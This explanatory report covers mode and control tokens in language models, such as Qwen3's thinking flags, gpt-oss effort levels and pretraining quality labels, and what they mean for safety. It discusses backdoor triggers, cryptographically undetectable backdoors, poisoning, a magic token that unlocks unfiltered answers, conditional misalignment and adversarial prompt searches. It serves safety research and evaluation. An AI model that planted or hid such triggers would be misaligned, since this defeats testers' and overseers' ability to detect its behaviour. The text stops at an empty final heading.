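# Mode and control tokens in language models: how they switch behaviour and what that means for safety

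## What mode and control tokens are, and which models use them

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of a word, that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Information about the specific situation, such as who is speaking or whether a calculator is available, has to reach the model through that sequence.

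A control token is a token or short fixed string in the input that a developer has trained the model to respond to with a particular kind of output. A mode token is a control token that selects a whole way of working, such as reasoning before answering, rather than only the tone of a reply.

Mode tokens appeal to companies largely for economic reasons. Written-out reasoning improves answers to hard problems but wastes time and money on easy ones, and a company with a switchable model can run one system instead of two. But the switch also means that two people asking the same model the same question can get different behaviour. Safety researchers want to know whether these tokens create separate personas, whether they act as hidden triggers, and whether they leave gaps in safety testing. All three questions depend on how the tokens work, so the report explains that first.

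### One conversation, as typed and as processed

OpenAI (2025) describes harmony, the format of its gpt-oss models, using the example of a user who types "What is 2 + 2?" into a chat window and gets back "2 + 2 = 4." The gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and see exactly what goes in and out.

In a full prompt, the question comes after a system message that the user never sees. The system message gives the model's identity, the date its training data ends, and today's date. It also sets the reasoning effort and lists the channels the model may write to. The user's message follows, and consists of an opening marker, the word "user", a marker that separates this header from the content, the question, and a closing marker. The prompt ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant".

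The model continues from there with a channel marker, the word "analysis" and a brief note that this is simple arithmetic. Then it opens another message, in a channel named "final", which holds the answer and ends with a marker that signals the software to stop. OpenAI's sample code lists this output as 36 tokens, of which the user sees eight.

Seven of the 36 are special tokens, vocabulary entries that the developer reserves for structure and that typed text does not normally produce. If a user types the characters of a marker, well-built software converts them into ordinary tokens for punctuation and letters, which makes it harder to forge a system message. The words "assistant", "analysis" and "final", and the line that sets the reasoning effort, are ordinary vocabulary. A control token therefore need not be a special token, and anyone could type much of the text that switches a model's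 behaviour.

The fixed frame of role markers and other tokens that software puts around a conversation is the chat template. Models learn the frame during training and depend on it: OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without harmony. The template also rewrites history. Once the model has given a final answer, the software drops the reasoning behind it before the next turn and swaps the stop marker for an ordinary end-of-message marker. (Reasoning that led to a tool call stays in, because the model has to pick up its thread when the result arrives.)

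### What the switches select, and who can set them

Some control tokens select a training objective, which is the task the model performs on a text. Many code models learn both to continue a file and to fill a gap in the middle of one, with special tokens marking the gap. UL2, which Google researchers built in 2022, learned several such tasks, with tokens to identify them. The model's developer fixes these tokens during training. Application builders can then use them, as a code editor does when the cursor is in the middle of a function, but users usually have no direct access to them.

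Role markers identify whose words the model is processing and how much authority those words have. gpt-oss has five roles, and OpenAI trained it to resolve conflicts between instructions by prioritizing them in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. OpenAI advises application builders to leave the identity line in the system message unchanged and put their own instructions in the developer message. Users write only the user message.

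With tool calls and output channels, the model writes the selecting token and the builder sets the limits. gpt-oss has one channel for reasoning, one mainly for tool calls and one for the final answer. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Muse Glimmer, a model designed to run on a user's own device. Every message begins with a header that names a recipient: the model itself, a particular tool, or the user. A message to the user ends the turn. The system prompt lists the valid recipients, and the model must choose from that list.

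In gpt-oss, a one-word name marks each channel, and the safety standard depends on the channel. OpenAI warns that it did not train the model to the same safety standards in the reasoning channel as in the final one, and it tells developers not to show users the reasoning because it might contain harmful content.

Reasoning controls are the most varied. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort them into on/off switches (Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5), named levels of effort (gpt-oss) and numeric limits on reasoning tokens (Seed-OSS). Newer open-weight models fit these categories loosely. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 at "high" and "max", and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling at 0.70 and 0.99 on a continuous scale. Who can set the control depends on the implementation.

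### Two implementations in the open

Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen3 models first learned to reason at length, from worked solutions and then from reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The developers then taught them to answer directly by fine-tuning them on a mixture of "thinking" and "non-thinking" examples. In the thinking examples, the input could include the flag /think, and the response contained reasoning between a pair of markers, followed by the answer. In the non-thinking examples, the input included /no_think, and the response began with the same pair of markers with nothing between them.

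This empty block keeps the format constant and also gives software a firmer way to switch thinking off than the flag, which is a request the model has learned to follow. An application builder can set an option in the chat template, which then writes the empty block at the start of the model's turn, before the model generates anything, so that the reasoning appears to be already over. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the prompts with thinking on and off for four sizes of Qwen3. Across all 541 prompts of a standard instruction-following test, the user's text began at the same position in both modes, and the prompts differed only in the empty block and the blank space after it. This makes Qwen3 convenient for experiments, since a difference between the modes cannot come from the wording of the question.

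Several smaller choices settled how the switch behaves:

- Some thinking examples carried no flag, so that reasoning became the default.
- In longer conversations the developers scattered both flags at random and trained the model to follow the last one.
- A later round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for switching when a flag told it to.
- The smaller models skipped most of this. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also recounts, they inherited both modes by learning from the outputs of the larger ones.

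The developers also found that they could stop the reasoning at a token limit, insert a sentence stating that time was short, and get a sensible answer from the unfinished reasoning. They had not explicitly trained for this. The ability is useful, and it also shows that training a model on two modes can produce intermediate behaviour that nobody designed.

The examples under the two flags differed in more than whether they included reasoning. The thinking examples reused questions from mathematics, code, logic and science, and the model being trained wrote the responses. The non-thinking examples also covered creative writing, role-play and a lot of translation. A model could in principle learn to associate /no_think with different subjects and a different manner, not only with answering without reasoning first. We can't tell from the training recipe alone whether it did.

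gpt-oss states the choice in words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training for three levels, low, medium and high, which a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message selects. The line is ordinary text, but it is a mode token all the same, because OpenAI trained the model to reason at a different length for each version of it. Medium is the default.

The effort level, set by one word in the system message, affects some tasks much more than others. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the larger gpt-oss model scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, without tools. On a set of health conversations with grading criteria that several physicians had agreed on, it scored 90.6%, 90.8% and 89.9% at the same levels.

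gpt-oss has no trained "off" level, and asking for one does not create it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers set the smaller model's effort to "none" and it still wrote to its reasoning channel in all 1,000 cases. Their scoring software had assumed that no reasoning would appear. It therefore graded reasoning and answer as one text, and it marked 95 answers to logic problems as unreadable. The researchers caught the mistake, but it is an easy one to make: they had recorded the mode they asked for and not the one they got.

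### How the leading models of late 2026 expose the choice

For the leading commercial models, the control is a parameter that an application sends with its request. The application's developer sets it, and the end user can change it only if the application offers a button or menu to do so.

| Model | Settings on offer | Form in which the choice reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Reasoning on or off; optional token limit | Public: a typed flag or an empty reasoning block |
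| gpt-oss | Low, medium, high | Public: a line in the system message |
| Muse Glimmer | Low, medium, high, xhigh | Public: a line in the system prompt |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Reasoning always on; effort sets its depth | Not public |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning on by default; off possible at effort "high" or below | Not public |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Not public |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | None, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Not public |

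Neither company's top model in the table lets users turn thinking off. Anthropic keeps thinking always on in Claude Fable 5.2. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a page for Amazon cloud customers, says that a request to disable thinking returns an error. Claude Opus 5 still lets users disable thinking within limits, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of effort but no "none", which is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster and more efficient model.

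Anthropic has also given the model part of the choice. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* explains that Claude decides whether to reason about each request and for how long, with the effort setting only guiding that decision. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, distinguish such implicit routing from hybrid thinking proper, in which a user's control token selects the mode. With implicit routing, a tester who fixes the effort setting may still get reasoning on some requests and none on others, so a single score can average over two modes in unknown proportions.

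How the parameter is implemented for these models is not public. It could become a special token, a line of text as in gpt-oss, a number, or a limit that the serving software enforces from outside the model. OpenAI designed harmony to mimic the interface it sells to developers, so a line of text is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess for its own commercial models. Outsiders can measure what a setting does in Claude and GPT-6, but they cannot study the token behind it or even be sure that there is one.

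### Three questions and a test for each

A persona is a stable set of traits and values that a model shows across many topics. A mode token creates a separate persona only if the model's behaviour under it differs in many traits at once, keeps differing when the subject changes, and does not appear in the other mode. A fair test would ask the model the same wide range of questions many times in both modes, on matters such as honesty, risk and deference to instructions, and check whether the gap between the modes exceeds the ordinary variation within each. Longer answers or better mathematics would not be enough, because a model can work through a problem differently without any change in its traits or values.

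Keeping modes separate is harder than the names of the settings suggest. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that even with thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out explicit inference in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions.

A token is a **hidden trigger** if it changes a model's behaviour in a way that matters for safety and that nobody disclosed to the users or testers concerned. Testers can measure the change by comparing the harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils), or the rate of deception or sabotage, with and without the token. They can then check whether the documentation discloses it. The reasoning channel of gpt-oss has a different safety standard, but OpenAI says so in its guide, so it is not a hidden trigger for anyone who has read the guide. The clearest example of a hidden trigger is a backdoor, which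 someone plants on purpose and conceals. A trigger that training created by accident, and that the developer never noticed, also counts because it is just as hidden from the people who rely on the model.

A mode or control token leaves an evaluation blind spot if it has a setting that can occur in use, that nobody tested, and in which the model behaves materially differently. A reasonable threshold for "materially" is a difference large enough to have changed the developer's decision to release the model or a customer's decision to use it.

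Which settings can occur depends on who has access. Customers of Claude Fable 5.2 cannot turn thinking off, so leaving its behaviour without thinking untested creates no gap in safety testing for them. Anyone who downloads Qwen3 can put any text into any part of the template. The tested settings may also differ from the usual ones. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reserves the highest reasoning strength for offline work and evaluations, so a safety score measured only at that level would describe a mode not intended for live conversation.

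A model can behave materially differently from one mode to another. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open-weight models thousands of harmful and harmless prompts, and collected 32 answers per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. Turning thinking on changed the majority outcome, from refusal to compliance or the reverse, for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Testing only one mode would have given a developer a poor estimate of behaviour in the other.

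## Theory: what training on labelled data should teach a model

A model learns to respond to a mode token when the token helps it predict its training data. Information theory limits how much a token can help, which explains why some tokens strongly change the model's behaviour while others have no effect.

In conditional training, each example has a prompt x, a mode m and an output y. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible:

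loss = −Σ log p(y | x, m)

The sum runs over all the examples, and p(y | x, m) is the probability that the model assigns to the output given the prompt and the mode. The less probable the output, the more it adds to the loss. This is the standard loss for fine-tuning a language model, with only the mode label added to the input. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* to train three safety behaviours into a Qwen3 model: lawful and helpful, unfiltered, and refusing.

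### How much a label can save

Even an ideal model can't bring the loss to zero, because the same prompt may have many reasonable outputs. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) measures the average uncertainty about the output that remains for a model that knows only the prompt. For a model that also knows the mode, the uncertainty falls to H(Y | X, M). *Steerable by Design* (2026) proves that these two quantities are the lowest average losses possible without and with a control signal. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

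I(Y; M | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, M)

Knowing the mode can lower the best achievable loss by at most this amount, which can't exceed the uncertainty about the mode itself. *MetaSR* (2026) uses this general limit to decide how much metadata is worth sending with a compressed image.

Suppose that every thinking example in the training data were a mathematics problem and every non-thinking example a translation request. The model could then infer the mode from the prompt alone and ignore the mode token without increasing its loss. If a user later turned thinking off for a mathematics problem, the model might reason anyway. The training data contain no such combination, so the loss would be the same whatever the model did in that case.

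Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examines models trained on artificial languages, with labels that describe the source of each text. The labels make it easier to learn the patterns of each source, but the model gets worse at working out the source from the text alone. This hardly matters when the prompt is long enough to make the source clear, but with a short prompt and no label, the model does worse than one trained without labels.

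### A worked example

If two modes are equally common, their outputs never overlap, and the prompts don't indicate which mode applies, a model without a mode token can do no better than give each mode a probability of one half. This uncertainty adds −ln(0.5) = 0.693 nats to its loss on every example (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A reliable token removes this added loss.

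If one mode makes up only 5% of the data, the best model without a token expects the common mode 95% of the time. Not knowing the mode adds 0.051 nats of loss on each common example and 2.996 on each rare one, an average of about 0.199. A token therefore reduces the average loss by less than before, but it reduces the loss on each rare example by more than four times as much. A small share of labelled data can still create strong pressure to learn the label.

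Si and colleagues built a training set that is close to this idealised case. They generated three answers to every safety prompt, one for each behaviour, so the prompt did not indicate which behaviour was wanted. With three equally common behaviours, the token can save up to ln(3), or 1.099 nats.

Most of the reduction in loss comes early in the output. If the two modes always begin with different tokens, all of it comes on the first token, because after that the output already shows which mode is active. Averaged over a 500-token answer, 0.693 nats is about 0.0014 nats per token, so a developer who watched only the average loss per token could easily miss when a model learned the switch.

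An accidental cue can provide part of the same reduction in loss. Suppose two modes are equally common and there is no token, but a quirk of formatting matches the mode in 90% of examples. A model that uses the quirk lowers its loss by 0.368 nats, about 53% of the reduction a perfect token would give. At 99% agreement, the reduction is 0.637 nats, or 92%. Qwen3's two kinds of training data differed in subject as well as in reasoning, so subject could have served as such a cue.

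If a reliable token marks the mode, an ideal model doesn't need an imperfect cue as well. But real training doesn't produce an ideal model, and if the cue matches the mode every time, the loss is the same whether the model uses the cue or the token. The model may learn to respond to either or both.

Experiments with inoculation prompting suggest that this happens in practice. The method adds an instruction to bad training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model shows less of it without the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives much the same explanation as the loss argument. The instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so the model is under less pressure to adopt it everywhere. The model may instead learn to show it only when a contextual cue appears. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behaviour to an invented "quarantine"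 token, but prompts that merely resembled the training prompts brought the behaviour back, a case of conditional misalignment. Replacing the token with English synonyms or negating the instruction often did so too, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

### Why a trigger looks like a mode token

A model with a mode token has one distribution of outputs when the input contains a certain string and another when it doesn't. A model with a backdoor trigger fits the same description, and training with the same loss can produce either.

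Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. In an experiment with image classifiers, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A tennis ball had a similar effect for its own category, which the classifier had learned from unaltered photographs. Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. In a language model's training data, that assumption would probably pick out the declared mode tokens first.

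Because the mathematics doesn't distinguish a mode token from a backdoor, the difference depends on whether the developer disclosed the switch, who can set it, and whether anyone tested the behaviour behind it. These criteria can conflict. Si and colleagues describe their tokens as explicit instructions for "secure, auditable environments" and deny that they are covert triggers. But the tokens are random strings that work like passwords, and the server inserts them where users never see them. The string that unlocks unfiltered answers is therefore a documented mode token for the operator but a hidden trigger for any customer or outside auditor who hasn't been told about it.

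### What the undetectable-backdoor theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in some settings, a tester cannot find a switch that a developer has worked hard to hide. The results are about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

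Their first theorem covers testers who can run the model but can't look inside. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The company adds a routine that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the routine determines the output. Since nobody can feasibly forge a signature, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

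The second theorem covers testers who can read all the weights and the training data, but it is much narrower. It applies to certain networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and the company tampers only with the random numbers used to create that layer. For one type of network, detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. For another, the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, a statistical problem. These backdoors are also easier to copy, because an observer who learns the change made to one input can apply it to any other.

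The second theorem does not cover language models. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and a pretrained model's weights don't follow one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to deep networks, but only those with a frozen random first layer and limits on how sharply the later layers respond. Its backdoor also makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is different from switching on a new behaviour.

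Bogdanov and colleagues also review an extension to language models that relies on scrambling programs until nobody can understand them. This method is far too inefficient to use, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another construction, which builds cryptography directly into a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. No efficient attacker can trigger the hidden behaviour without the key, but someone who inspects the weights might detect the construction. None of these results shows how to hide a switch in an ordinarily trained language model from a tester who has its weights.

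The first theorem is more worrying for commercial models, which outsiders can only query. Its signature check wraps around an existing model, so it should in principle also work for a model that writes text, but a developer would have to add it deliberately.

Ordinary training on poisoned examples can't achieve the same protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the trigger rule to a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can install the rule, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover it by the same training. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

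This is reassuring only for a defender who already has examples of the trigger. It doesn't show how to find a first example or how to tell that a backdoor exists. Someone looking for an accidental trigger usually starts without knowing either.

### One character or several

The loss determines an ideal model's behaviour only for combinations of prompt and mode that occur in training. For other combinations, behaviour depends on how the model generalises from the mode token. The model may treat the token as a request for the same assistant to work in a different style, or as a sign that a different character is speaking.

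Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Insecure code that the user didn't request suggests malice, among other things, and fine-tuning on such code makes models more hostile on unrelated subjects. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the same output suggests only that the assistant follows instructions, and fine-tuning on it doesn't cause this hostility.

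For mode tokens, the theory suggests asking whether one character could plausibly produce the outputs in both modes. A careful assistant might well skip its reasoning when given a flag to do so, which means one character is enough to explain Qwen3's switch. A second character better explains a model that gives unfiltered harmful answers after a random string.

The two accounts make different predictions about topics outside a mode's training. Suppose a developer trains a mode only on programming and then tests it on medical advice. If there is one character, its honesty and caution should be about the same in both modes, even if the answers differ in length and thoroughness. Traits trained in one mode should also appear in the other. If there are two characters, a whole set of traits should appear in the medical answers when the token is present and disappear when it is absent. A change in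 refusals alone, like the one Ri and colleagues found, fits either account.

There is some evidence that the Assistant's preferences leak across role markers into the user's text. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin flip. Heads would give Claude a task it usually prefers, and tails one it usually avoids. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the pretrained model it was built from gave roughly even odds across variants of the test. The chat template still made a large difference, though. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and continued the file.

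Marks and colleagues also consider a middle position, in which training creates a simple router that chooses between characters. They imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case the system misleads people although neither character is lying, and a test for a lying character could miss it. A mode token could signal such a switch.

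Critics doubt that the theory predicts enough. In the comments on a forum copy of *the persona selection model*, one reader argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory would also have fitted a model that stayed friendly after training on such code. One reply defending the theory was that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. That is a fair answer for this experiment, but the theory still needs to make predictions in advance. Another commenter offered one for models that have to choose between several sets of rules. Failures should look like bad judgement if a character makes the choice, whereas a mechanical process should drop rules whether or not that fits the character.

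Other critics question whether characters are the right unit of analysis. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that reasoning depends largely on machinery for producing several answers, comparing them and picking one. A character's values influence which answers the model produces and which one it picks, but the machinery itself has little to do with character. On this view, thinking mode should affect how well a model searches for an answer more than it affects the model's values. Marks and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether models treat written reasoning as part of the Assistant's behaviour.

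*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* objects that the Assistant isn't just one role among many. A model that plays John F. Kennedy while it fixes code will keep seeing evidence that it isn't Kennedy, whereas the Assistant role fits what it observes. Training in which the model acts and sees the results should therefore favour one accurate self-model. Modes should then agree on facts the model can check, such as which tools it has, but could still differ in traits that its experience doesn't contradict.

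Trained character may also be tied to a format. *character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested three small models, each fine-tuned into ten different personas. A classifier identified the personas well from chat replies, scoring 0.86 to 0.94 out of 1. When the same models wrote emails while using tools, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, still well above chance. Some of the drop may come from the email format, since people also write less distinctively in work emails, and the test didn't include emails written in ordinary chat. Still, the results suggest that a mode's character can be clear in familiar formats and fade in others, which neither account predicts in its simple form.

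The choice may also be a matter of degree. *Many Are My Names* (2026) finds that role-play personas share a core of internal features with the Assistant and diverge from it gradually across layers. A mode can also behave strangely without containing a second character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role, which suggests that the training damaged their ability to keep characters apart.

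## Pretraining experiments: tokens that name the task or the quality of the data

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict ordinary text, mostly from the web. Developers usually add mode tokens later, but some researchers have added control tokens during pretraining. These experiments isolate the effect of a label fairly well, because researchers can apply it to billions of words by a fixed rule and compare the resulting model with one trained on similar text without the label.

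### Where the idea came from

In 2016, Google researchers trained one network to translate between many languages by starting each input with a token for the target language. The network could then translate between some pairs of languages that it had never seen paired in training. Translation systems often train on sentence pairs whose source side is itself a rough machine translation. In 2019, another Google team added a tag to those source sentences to mark their origin, then left the tag out when they used the system. This let the system learn from the extra text without treating rough input as normal.

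Language models adopted both uses. In 2019, Salesforce trained CTRL on documents that began with "control codes", which named, for example, the domain a text came from. Users could then steer the model with the same codes. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, credit CTRL as the first model of this kind. For T5, released the same year as CTRL, Google put a short phrase in ordinary words before each input to name the task, such as summarising or translating into German.

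### UL2: three training tasks in one model

*UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) turned the task label into a mode token. The researchers wanted one model that was good at both understanding and continuing text. They trained it to restore partly hidden text, which they call denoising, and varied how much they hid and where. Three numbers define each version of the task: the average length of a gap, the share of the text hidden, and the number of gaps.

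| Token | Average gap | Share hidden | Example in a 512-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (regular) | 3 or 8 tokens | 15% | About 26 gaps of 3 tokens |
| S (sequential) | A quarter of the text, always at the end | 25% | The last 128 tokens |
| X (extreme) | 3 or 8 tokens | 50% | About 32 gaps of 8 tokens |
| X (extreme) | 64 tokens | 15% or 50% | About 4 gaps of 64 tokens, at 50% |

The R task comes from T5, and the S task is close to what an ordinary language model does. The X (extreme) task lies between them and covers any setting whose gaps average about 12 tokens or more, or that hides at least 30% of the text. The seven settings (two for R, one for S and four for X) each made up about a seventh of the training examples.

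The researchers put a "paradigm token" (R, S or X) before each example to name the task. After pretraining, they could put one of these tokens before a new prompt, even one with no gaps to fill, to switch the model to the corresponding mode.

They changed only the token to see whether it mattered. The model had trained on 7 billion tokens, and each prompt contained one worked example. They tested it on XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles, and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The XSum summaries were scored with Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

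| Token at test time | XSum (Rouge-1) | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 38.3 |
| R | 13.5 | 38.5 |
| S | 11.6 | 38.5 |
| X | 8.9 | 38.7 |

The wrong token lowered scores much more than the right one raised them. X cut the model's summarising score by a third, while R added only 0.3 points to the score without a token. Differences that small, including all those on SuperGLUE, could easily be noise. The summaries were also poor with every token; a larger UL2 model trained specifically on this task scored 43.3. Because the researchers changed the token only at test time, the experiment doesn't show whether training with tokens made the model better than training on the same tasks without them.

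It is also surprising that R did best. Tay and colleagues thought R's short gaps would help a model acquire knowledge more than learn to write fluently, and S is the task most like writing. When they removed the S task from the training mixture in a separate comparison, the summarising score (on a related measure, Rouge-L) fell from 11.5 to 7.3. Practice at continuing text evidently helped with summaries, yet the S token was not the best way to bring out that skill. Skills learned on one task had probably carried over to the others.

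UL2's tokens therefore select skills, though they don't separate them perfectly. The results don't show whether tokens can also select character, because the researchers built all three tasks from the same collection of web pages, so no token went with a particular tone, opinion or attitude to rules. A token can help a model predict only what varies with it in the data, which here was the pattern of gaps. Counting shared words in summaries also wouldn't have detected a difference in honesty if one had arisen.

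A follow-up showed that a developer can add such tokens late in training, with little extra computation. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on the three tasks for about 1.3 billion more tokens. This added 0.16% to the original computation and used no new sources of text. The resulting model, U-PaLM, beat PaLM on 21 of 26 language tasks and could fill gaps in the middle of a prompt, which PaLM could not.

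In one example, the researchers asked U-PaLM a question in English and requested an answer in Vietnamese. Only the token for continuing text produced the correct answer in Vietnamese. With no token, the model gave a vaguer word that covers both green and blue. The example was chosen for illustration, and the paper gives no scores by token, but it shows how a test without tokens could miss something a model can do.

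### Good and bad tokens

Quality labels bear more directly on safety than task labels do, because they mark behaviour that the developer doesn't want. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested them on offensive language, private information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Their models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text.

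They split each document into sentences, or into lines for code, and scored every piece automatically. A classifier rated offensiveness, for example. Pieces that scored well enough got a "good" token in front and the rest got a "bad" token, except for a random 1% that got neither. The model then trained on the whole sequence:

loss = −log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

Here each x is a sentence and each c is the token before it. Unlike the loss in the theory section, this one also trains the model to predict each c, so the model learns both what bad sentences look like and when one is likely to come next.

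When the researchers generated text, they started with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero, so that the model couldn't produce the bad token partway through and continue with the kind of text it marks. The average toxicity score over 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model.

Filtering, the obvious alternative to labelling, also worked well. The researchers threw out documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted content on all three problems, and it beat the good token on code style. On private information and code, however, it also moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, a much larger model that the researchers used as a reference for general ability. Measuring similarity to GPT-3 favours models trained in the ordinary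 way, and the results didn't always agree with direct tests. On a set of programming problems, for example, filtering did better than labelling.

Labelling the data from the start of training worked better than adding labels later. On private information, where a lower score is better, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013. A model trained without labels on the first half of the data and with labels on the rest scored 0.0018.

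Models could still produce the unwanted behaviour after the good token. Korbak and colleagues used another model to search for harmful prompts over ten rounds, always with the good token in front and the bad one blocked. On average, the labelled models stayed up to ten times better than ordinary ones on offensive language and private information, but their scores kept getting worse without levelling off. The worst prompt for offensive language scored 0.16 on the labelled model and 0.96 on the ordinary one. For private information, the labelled model did worse on the worst prompt, scoring 0.058 against 0.036. The successful prompts looked much like the unwanted data, so text resembling bad training data could bring out the behaviour without the bad token.

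Training made bad sentences as likely as possible after the bad token, so an ideal model would produce offensive text there as often as it occurs among the sentences labelled bad. Offensive text is more common in those sentences than in the training data as a whole, so the model would produce it more often than an ordinary model would. The main experiments did not measure this because they always blocked the bad token.

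### Safety Pretraining: a warning inside the text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on web text in which only harmful passages were labelled. They scored the text for harm and inserted a warning tag into each unsafe passage at random positions amounting to 5% of its length.

The tag also serves as an alarm while the model writes. In the method they call Safe Beam Search, the software keeps several possible continuations of a text at once. At each step:

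1. It extends each continuation by one token, in several ways.
2. For each result, it checks how likely the model thinks the warning tag is to come next.
3. It discards the half with the highest probability of a tag.
4. From the remainder, it keeps the continuations that the model finds most likely overall.

Korbak and colleagues chose a mode in advance, whereas this method never puts the tag in the prompt and relies on the model to recognise where a text is heading.

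The researchers measured at three points in training how often the models complied with harmful requests. Straight after pretraining, the rate was 44% for an ordinary model and 11% for one pretrained with their full set of safety measures. After further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, all the models scored near zero. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, the ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's rose only to about 8%. A developer who tested only after the second stage would have seen little difference between these two models.

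The tag was one of several measures, and the researchers added the others step by step. All these rates come from after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten with context and explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts about why things are harmful | 20.0% |

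Adding the tag brought the rate down to about 8%. Maini and colleagues do not make clear whether this figure includes Safe Beam Search, so it's hard to tell how much of the last improvement came from the tag rather than the decoding method. When they introduced the tag only during instruction training, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%. Timing may not account for the whole difference, because the model with the earlier tag also seems to have been trained on the rewritten and educational texts. Among the tag frequencies they tried (3%, 5% and 10% of positions), 5% worked best.

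Average scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, at 42.8% with raw text and 42.9% with all the added texts. The effect on over-refusal is less clear. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its test on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful showed none.

### Labels for source and quality in 2025 and 2026

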